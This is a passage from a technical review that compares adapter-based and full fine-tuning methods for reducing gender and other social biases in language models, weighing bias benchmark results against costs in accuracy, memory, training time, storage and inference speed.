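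In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on debiased text. They also trained adapters for the same models on a similar amount of the original text, a control that most earlier work lacks.

To debias the text, they removed strongly worded stereotypes and replaced some male words with female ones, because male words were about two and a half times as common. One version left the swaps unchecked, while the other used a language model to reject swaps that made a sentence ungrammatical or false. A human judge approved 77 of 100 decisions in the checked version and 40 of 100 in the unchecked one.

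The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. BBQ is the question-answering test, and its ideal bias score is 0. The last two columns show the share of gendered words that are female in the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a ...". These shares are calculated from the published scores, which measure the distance from an even split.

| Llama 3.1 8B | General ability (HellaSwag) | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ bias, ambiguous questions | Female words, "female" jobs | Female words, "male" jobs |
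|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0 | 64.1 | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| LoRA, original text | 53.6 | 60.3 | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| LoRA, plain swaps | 54.0 | 63.1 | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| LoRA, checked swaps | 54.6 | 62.5 | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

Both debiased versions score better than the original model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, but LoRA training on the original text improves both scores more. Görge and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent debiasing in such experiments may come from the extra training itself.

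The results for job completions are more favourable. The share of female words differs by 50 percentage points between "female" and "male" jobs in the original model and by 40 after training on the original text. The difference falls to 21 points with plain swaps and 27 with checked swaps. In the other two models, it is also smaller with swapped text than without. Swapping therefore seems to weaken the link between gender and occupation, but it makes the model favour female words overall. The one-way replacement is a likely cause, and two-sided CDA might avoid this problem.

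Görge and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. They argue that LoRA suits debiasing because the aim is to adjust behaviour rather than add knowledge, and because earlier work found that it causes less forgetting. They also note that their 18.7 million tokens of training text may be too few to override what the models learned in pretraining.

### Moving debiasing weights to another model

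Companies often release a text-generating model in two versions, the original and one trained further to follow instructions. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LoRA weights trained on the original version also work in the instruction-tuned one.

BiasUnlearn trains on sentences from StereoSet instead of ordinary swapped text. It lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences, raises that of their opposites, and penalises changes on unrelated sentences. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias falls below 50, the method reverses which of the first two sets it makes more probable. It was tested on two sizes of GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

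| StereoSet score, all kinds of bias | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 65.19 | 67.69 |
| Original version with BiasUnlearn | 49.92 | 51.71 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 65.23 | 66.04 |
| Instruction-tuned version with BiasUnlearn | 49.18 | 48.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version with transferred weights | 53.61 | 50.75 |

The transferred weights do almost as well as weights trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, and the language modelling score falls by at most 1.2 points. A StereoSet score near 50 is weaker evidence here than usual, because training uses other StereoSet sentences and stops when the scores get close to 50. CrowS-Pairs scores also move close to 50, but Liu and colleagues used a different saved version of each model for that benchmark. GPT-4 judged about half as many of Llama's gender-related text continuations to be biased, which is independent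 evidence of progress, but the share hardly changed in conversations.

They conclude that bias becomes fixed in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning, so that models built on a debiased original "will also be essentially unbiased". The instruction-tuned versions are indeed about as biased as the originals. But the experiment does not test whether debiasing persists. If W is an original weight matrix, D the change from instruction tuning and C the debiasing correction, the transferred model uses

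W + D + C.

The developer adds C after instruction tuning, so the tuning could not have weakened it. A test for fairness forgetting would need to start from W + C, apply instruction tuning and measure bias again. The transfer is still useful because developers can apply one correction to several versions of a model. The study does not compare BiasUnlearn with a full fine-tuning baseline.

### Switching the adapter on when the input needs it

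A debiasing adapter normally changes the model's answer to every input, including arithmetic problems. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches its adapter on only for inputs that resemble a known gender stereotype. A small model measures how close each input is in meaning to the nearest of 3,953 stereotype descriptions. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.60, the system uses the LoRA weights. Otherwise, it uses the original model.

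The LoRA training, which does not rely on swapped words either, penalises the difference between the model's next-word probabilities with and without a stereotype in the input, for example that women lack technical competence. A further term brings the predictions closer to those the model makes when the input contains a fair statement on the same subject.

The reductions in bias are moderate. CrowS-Pairs scores fall from 59.06 to 55.63 for Phi-4-mini, from 57.50 to 56.25 for Qwen3-4B, and from 63.44 to 59.38 for Llama-3.1-8B. StereoSet scores remain between 64 and 68. Lan and colleagues compare Acmite with five other debiasing methods but not with full fine-tuning on the same objective.

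Their test of the switch on Phi-4-mini also shows what the adapter costs when it is always on:

| Phi-4-mini | Science questions (ARC) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 61.26 | 80.89 | 77.15 |
| Adapter always on | 57.51 | 77.71 | 69.21 |
| Adapter switched by input | 61.60 | 81.20 | 76.93 |

The always-on adapter lowers accuracy by three to eight points. Acmite's switch avoids this loss of general ability mainly by leaving the adapter off, which it does for about 99% of the science and mathematics questions and 91% of the common-sense ones.

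Lowering the threshold to 0.55 turns the adapter on for 97% of CrowS-Pairs inputs but worsens the score from 55.63 to 58.13. This is odd if the adapter reduces bias wherever it is active. One possible cause is that the switch treats the two sentences of a pair as separate inputs. The benchmark would then sometimes compare a probability from the adapted model with one from the original, and part of the improvement could come from that mismatch. Using the same setting for both sentences would rule this out.

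The switch also depends on recognising a risky input. A request to describe a new surgeon may contain no stereotype, yet the model can still default to describing a man.

### How far the BERT findings carry over

In some settings, small sets of added weights can also match full fine-tuning at reducing gender bias in text-generating models. Besides the GPT-2 experiment with short examples, *BA-DPO* (2026) compares the two methods directly. It corrects a gender-related bias that a model picks up when it learns from preferences between answers. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, LoRA removed 93% and 84% of the bias on two measures, compared with 90% and 79% for full fine-tuning. LoRA needed a learning rate ten times as high, the same ratio that Xie and Lukasiewicz chose for gender. The comparison used a single seed and no swapped text.

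Results for race and religion are also weak in GPT-2. A gender adapter leaves language modelling intact in BERT but not in GPT-2, and Acmite's losses show that later adapters can also reduce performance.

Evidence on prompting contradicts the BERT finding that intrinsic bias poorly predicts bias in a task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights on working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often each model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male. The results with and without a task prompt correlated at 0.94 or higher. The correlation is this high partly because they used the same measure and sentences both times, whereas the BERT studies usually compared different tests. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged. The results suggest that debiasing a model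 before prompting should help, but Sivakumar and colleagues did not test a debiasing adapter.

When developers train a text-generating model for a task, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning has no consistent effect on fairness (Ding, Liu and colleagues, *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, 2024). The experiments included Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and the findings match the mixed results for set-ups A and E in smaller models.

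Fairness forgetting remains untested for debiasing adapters in text-generating models. Parihar and colleagues measure GPT-2's bias on biographies, sentence similarity and inference, but they compare ways of writing the swapped text, not adapters with full fine-tuning. A direct test would add LoRA weights trained on swapped text to a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, then train the model on increasing amounts of task data, once updating all the weights and once updating only a new task adapter. It would also need the control from Görge and colleagues.

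## What adapters save and what they cost

The adapter papers call their method efficient, which can refer to the number of weights changed in training, the memory and time training takes, the storage the finished models need, or the computation needed each time a model is used. An adapter can cut the number of trained weights by more than 99% but save far less training time, and it makes the finished model slightly slower.

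Xie and Lukasiewicz measured the memory and time needed to debias BERT Base for gender on one graphics processor (GPU). In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) measured how fast BERT Base runs with adapters trained for ordinary tasks.

| BERT Base | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 109.5 million | 0.3 million |
| Memory for debiasing | about 19 GB | 12–17 GB |
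| Time for debiasing | about 6 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Weights to store for each further version | 109.5 million | 0.3 million |
| Speed in use | 100% | 94–96% |

Compared with full fine-tuning, the number of trained weights falls by 99.7%, but memory use falls by 11–37% and training time by 17–33%. These memory and time ranges also cover prompt tuning and a related method, and the paper has no separate figures for adapters. For GPT-2, memory use falls from about 18 GB to 15–16 GB and training time from about 7 hours to 5.

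### Why training time falls by only about a third

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025, explains the gap by counting multiplications. For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, one training step has three parts, each of which takes N² multiplications per token:

1. The model computes the matrix's output.
2. The training program passes the error signal back through the matrix to the layers below.
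3. It works out how the matrix itself should change.

Freezing the matrix removes only the third part of the work. The error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, so about two thirds remains.

The same count works for BERT's adapters, leaving aside the output layer and the comparisons between tokens in the attention part. Each BERT Base layer has about 7.08 million weights, so full fine-tuning takes 3 × 7.08 = 21.2 million multiplications per token and layer. With a bottleneck size of 16, an adapter has about 0.025 million weights, and the total is

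2 × 7.08 + 3 × 0.025 = 14.2 million,

or 67% of the work. The measured time was 67–83%.

A smaller adapter would save little computation. The religion adapters have a bottleneck size of 384 and 24 times as many weights as the gender adapters, but by this count they need only 12% more computation. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LoRA on OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Raising the rank from 1 to 14 multiplied the number of trained weights by 14, but it changed time and energy by only a few per cent and did not always increase them.

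Rücklé and colleagues found that training steps took 27–38% less time with one adapter per layer than with full fine-tuning. The saving can exceed a third partly because backpropagation can stop at the lowest adapter.

### Where the memory goes

In *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026) divide training memory into four parts: the model's weights, the gradients (which give the direction of each weight's update), the optimiser's records of earlier gradients, and the activations. Activations are intermediate results from the forward pass that the training program needs again in the backward pass to compute the gradients.

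Freezing the base model removes almost all of the gradients and optimiser state. With 32-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser, these take 12 bytes per weight, or about 1.3 GB for BERT Base. Activations probably take up most of the 19 GB, and they grow with the amount of text in each batch.

Papers differ on whether freezing weights reduces activation memory. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) says activation memory stays the same. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) says a frozen matrix's activations no longer need to be stored, but those for attention, normalisation and other non-linear steps still do. The BERT measurements fit the second account better, since memory fell by 2–7 GB and gradients and optimiser records explain only 1.3 GB of that.

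The number of trained weights does not reliably predict memory use. Tenison and colleagues compared LoRA with IA3, which only rescales some of a model's internal signals. On Llama 3.2 1B, IA3's trained weights numbered 0.01% of the model's total and LoRA's 0.45%, but IA3 used slightly more memory on reasoning tasks (19.8 GB against 19.1 GB).

The benefit is greater for models much larger than BERT. For a model with 8 billion weights, 12 bytes per weight comes to 96 GB of memory, and freezing the weights avoids almost all of it. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

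### Savings per update and total cost

An adapter reduces the computation needed for each update, but the total also depends on the number of updates. Lauscher and colleagues trained ADELE for two epochs on 105 million sentences, so the model processed about 211 million. Fatemi and colleagues retrained all of RoBERTa's weights using 100,000 updates with 256 passages each, or 25.6 million passages. If the sentences and passages were similar in length, ADELE needed more than five times as much computation, even though it trained less than 1% as many weights.

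Adapters can be trained on less text. Xie and Lukasiewicz used a fifth of their swapped Wikipedia text and finished in hours. Still, ADELE's small number of trained weights doesn't show that it needs little computation overall. A fair comparison would measure the computation each method needs to reach the same level of bias.

Adapters can also need more passes through the data. In the pronoun experiment by Xie and Lukasiewicz, GPT-2 did best with 50 passes using an adapter and 20 using full fine-tuning. Even with each adapter pass taking two thirds as much computation, the adapter needed about 1.7 times as much in total. For BERT, the adapter needed fewer passes, 20 compared with 30 for full fine-tuning.

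Fusing adapters removes much of their advantage over full fine-tuning. DAM, the fused method in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trains 24.8 million weights on BERT Base, 28 times as many as ADELE and 23% as many as full fine-tuning. Rücklé and colleagues found that training ran at 92% of the speed of full fine-tuning with two fused adapters and at 53% with eight. Fusing several debiasing adapters may therefore take longer than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer weights.

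### Storing models for several tasks

Adapters save most in storage. Suppose that a company needs BERT Base for five tasks, each with and without debiasing. With full fine-tuning, it stores ten complete models:

10 × 109.5 million = 1.1 billion weights.

With ADELE-sized adapters, it stores one base model, one debiasing adapter and ten task adapters:

109.5 million + 11 × 0.885 million = 119 million weights.

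At four bytes per weight, that is about 0.5 GB instead of 4.4 GB. (Both totals leave out the small output layer for each task.)

The company needs ten task adapters because it has to train each debiased version on top of the debiasing adapter. Storage therefore falls by almost 90%, but the company still needs ten task training runs.

DAM halves the number of task adapters because each one works with or without the debiasing part. However, each task needs its own fusion layer of about 21 million weights and a debiasing adapter trained on that task's texts. With adapters the same size as ADELE's, the total for one protected attribute would be about 225 million weights, nearly twice as many as with stacking but a fifth as many as in the ten full copies.

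The saving depends on freezing the base model during task training, as in set-ups D and E. If the developer inserts a debiasing adapter and then updates the base model (set-ups B and C), each task again needs a complete copy of the model, plus the adapter.

Sharing a base model also saves memory when the models are in use. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold a single base model with many LoRA adapters and process requests for different adapters in the same batch. Ten fully fine-tuned models would each need memory for a full set of weights.

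### Slower answers

After training, a fully fine-tuned model runs at the same speed as the original, but a model with adapters runs slower because they add steps to every layer. Rücklé and colleagues found that BERT Base ran 4–5% slower with one adapter per layer and 4–6% slower with two. The 4–6% figure is the closest available estimate for set-up D, which also has two adapters per layer, although D places them one directly after the other.

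The slowdown is small for a research project but can matter to a company that answers millions of requests a day, because it lasts as long as the model is in use. If debiasing with an adapter saves two hours of GPU time but makes the model 5% slower, the extra running time cancels the saving after about 40 hours of continuous operation. LoRA avoids the slowdown if the developer merges its weights into the base model, but the result is again a complete copy of the model.

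Fusing adapters makes a model much slower. Rücklé and colleagues measured a model with two fused adapters at 64% of the speed of a fully fine-tuned model, and one with eight at 38%. The speed of a model with *MAFIA*'s four fused debiasing adapters would probably fall between these figures, before counting the task adapter.

They also recovered some speed by removing the fused adapters with the lowest average weights in each layer. With two of the eight left, task performance was about the same and the model ran 68% faster. In DAM, the task adapter receives nearly all the weight and the debiasing adapters very little, so this rule would remove the debiasing adapters first. A developer who applies it to debiasing adapters should measure bias again.

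### A new adapter for every bias

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, object that reducing N kinds of bias requires training N adapters, which they consider inefficient. They instead train a small "editor" network that uses the gradient of a debiasing loss to calculate changes to selected weights of the language model. They can train one editor on gender, race and religion together.

Three ADELE-sized adapters add only 2.4% to the size of BERT Base, so the objection concerns training time rather than storage. The main reply is that developers can reuse the adapters across tasks. Training three debiasing adapters takes three runs, however many tasks follow, while debiasing separately for each bias within each of five tasks would take 15. Lauscher and colleagues propose this kind of reuse, with one adapter per bias and developers choosing which ones to use in each application.

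Choosing freely among stacked debiasing adapters requires more training. Three debiasing adapters allow 2³ = 8 combinations, counting the one with none. Because a task adapter depends on the adapters below it, covering all eight combinations for five tasks would take 40 task adapters. These would add only 35 million weights in total, but the developer would have to train every one. Reusing debiasing adapters therefore takes the least training when a developer settles on one combination for all tasks.

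A single adapter can also learn from several kinds of swaps at once, so each bias does not always need its own adapter. *MAFIA* trained one on four kinds, but the adapter left the average similarity gap unchanged.

The *BIASEDIT* results also do not show that editing takes less compute than training an adapter. Training a gender editor for Mistral-7B takes about five hours on one GPU, and the experiments do not include an adapter for comparison. On Llama3-8B, the editor lowers the StereoSet gender score from 72.25 to 49.18, a much larger change than most adapters achieve, though it was trained on other StereoSet sentences. The language modelling score falls by 13.4 points for gender, 11.8 for race and 10.0 for religion. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, drops from 70.0 to 65.2. Xu and colleagues report "little to no impact" on language modelling, which is inconsistent with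 these figures.

### Factual knowledge

A model debiased with an adapter might also remember more facts than one debiased by full fine-tuning, because the original weights stay frozen. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested this with LAMA, a collection of four datasets in which the model fills in the missing word of a factual statement. The table shows how often the correct word was among BERT's ten most probable answers after debiasing for gender.

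| BERT Base on LAMA | Original model | Full fine-tuning for debiasing | Debiasing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 28.7% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| T-REx | 56.9% | 53.7% | 51.7% |
| ConceptNet | 38.8% | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| SQuAD | 44.6% | 47.2% | 44.3% |

The adapter does slightly better than full fine-tuning on Google-RE and worse on the other three datasets. On Google-RE, it loses almost a quarter of the original model's correct answers. In GPT-2, full fine-tuning does better on two datasets, the adapter does better on one, and they tie on the fourth. All these results come from single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that adapters preserve factual recall better than full fine-tuning.

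A developer who debiases a model with an adapter can restore every answer lost in debiasing by removing the adapter. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy of the original model to do this.

### Forgetting after full debiasing

Freezing looks more useful in the experiments by Fatemi and colleagues, in which retraining all of RoBERTa's weights lowered its average score on eight language tasks from 86.5 to 80.2. Their own method, GEEP, freezes the whole model and trains new input vectors for 303 professions. These vectors contain about 233,000 weights, fewer than an ADELE adapter. GEEP scored 83.3, avoiding about half of the loss.

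The higher average came from freezing the rest of the model. In a control experiment, the researchers added the same new vectors but also updated all the other weights, and the average was only 80.4.

They also repeated both kinds of training on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any gendered words:

| RoBERTa, average over eight tasks | Original sentences | Sentences with gender swaps |
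|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Only new profession vectors trained (GEEP) | 85.1 | 83.3 |

The model scored 86.5 without further training. Full retraining on the original sentences lowered the score by 5.1 points, and swapping lowered it by only another 1.2. Most of the loss therefore comes from further training on a narrow set of texts rather than from debiasing. Training on more varied text might prevent much of it, even if every weight is still updated.

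Stopping earlier would also help. After 20,000 of its 100,000 updates, GEEP averaged 85.9 on the language tasks and scored 64.3% on Winogender, a test of whom a pronoun refers to. The remaining 80,000 updates raised the Winogender score by 0.2 points, to 64.5%, and lowered the language-task average by 2.6 points.

The effect was much smaller in BERT, whose average score fell from 82.0 to 81.3 with full retraining and to 81.6 with GEEP. Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT for only 10,000 updates, on text closer in size and source to its original data. GEEP changes the model's input, whereas an adapter changes the signals inside each layer. The results support freezing the pretrained weights in general, but adapters still need to be tested on the same eight tasks.

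### Accuracy on the task

Learning the task through an adapter can also reduce accuracy. ADELE loses about three points on MNLI when only a task adapter learns the task. Xie and Lukasiewicz found a similar loss in F1 on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can link pronouns to people identified by their occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", for example, the model has to identify whether "he" refers to the physician or the secretary. This sentence comes from the harder half of the test, which contains no grammatical clues.

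| BERT Base on WinoBias | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences that go against it | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning for the task | 70.95 | 68.04 | 69.50 | 2.91 |
| Adapter trained on the task | 66.50 | 65.99 | 66.25 | 0.51 |
| Prompt tuning on the task | 56.56 | 53.33 | 54.95 | 3.23 |

The adapter performs worse than full fine-tuning on both kinds of sentence. It nearly closes the gap because it loses more points where the stereotype helps (4.5) than where it misleads (2.1). People whose jobs go against the stereotype would still get more correct results from the fully fine-tuned model. Training fewer weights does not reliably narrow the gap either, since prompt tuning trains the fewest and has the widest gap. Each figure comes from a single run.

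All three models started from the original BERT, so the small gap is not evidence that a debiasing adapter works or that its effect lasts. The 3.25-point loss occurred without a debiasing adapter, so ADELE's similar loss on MNLI may come largely from the task adapter.
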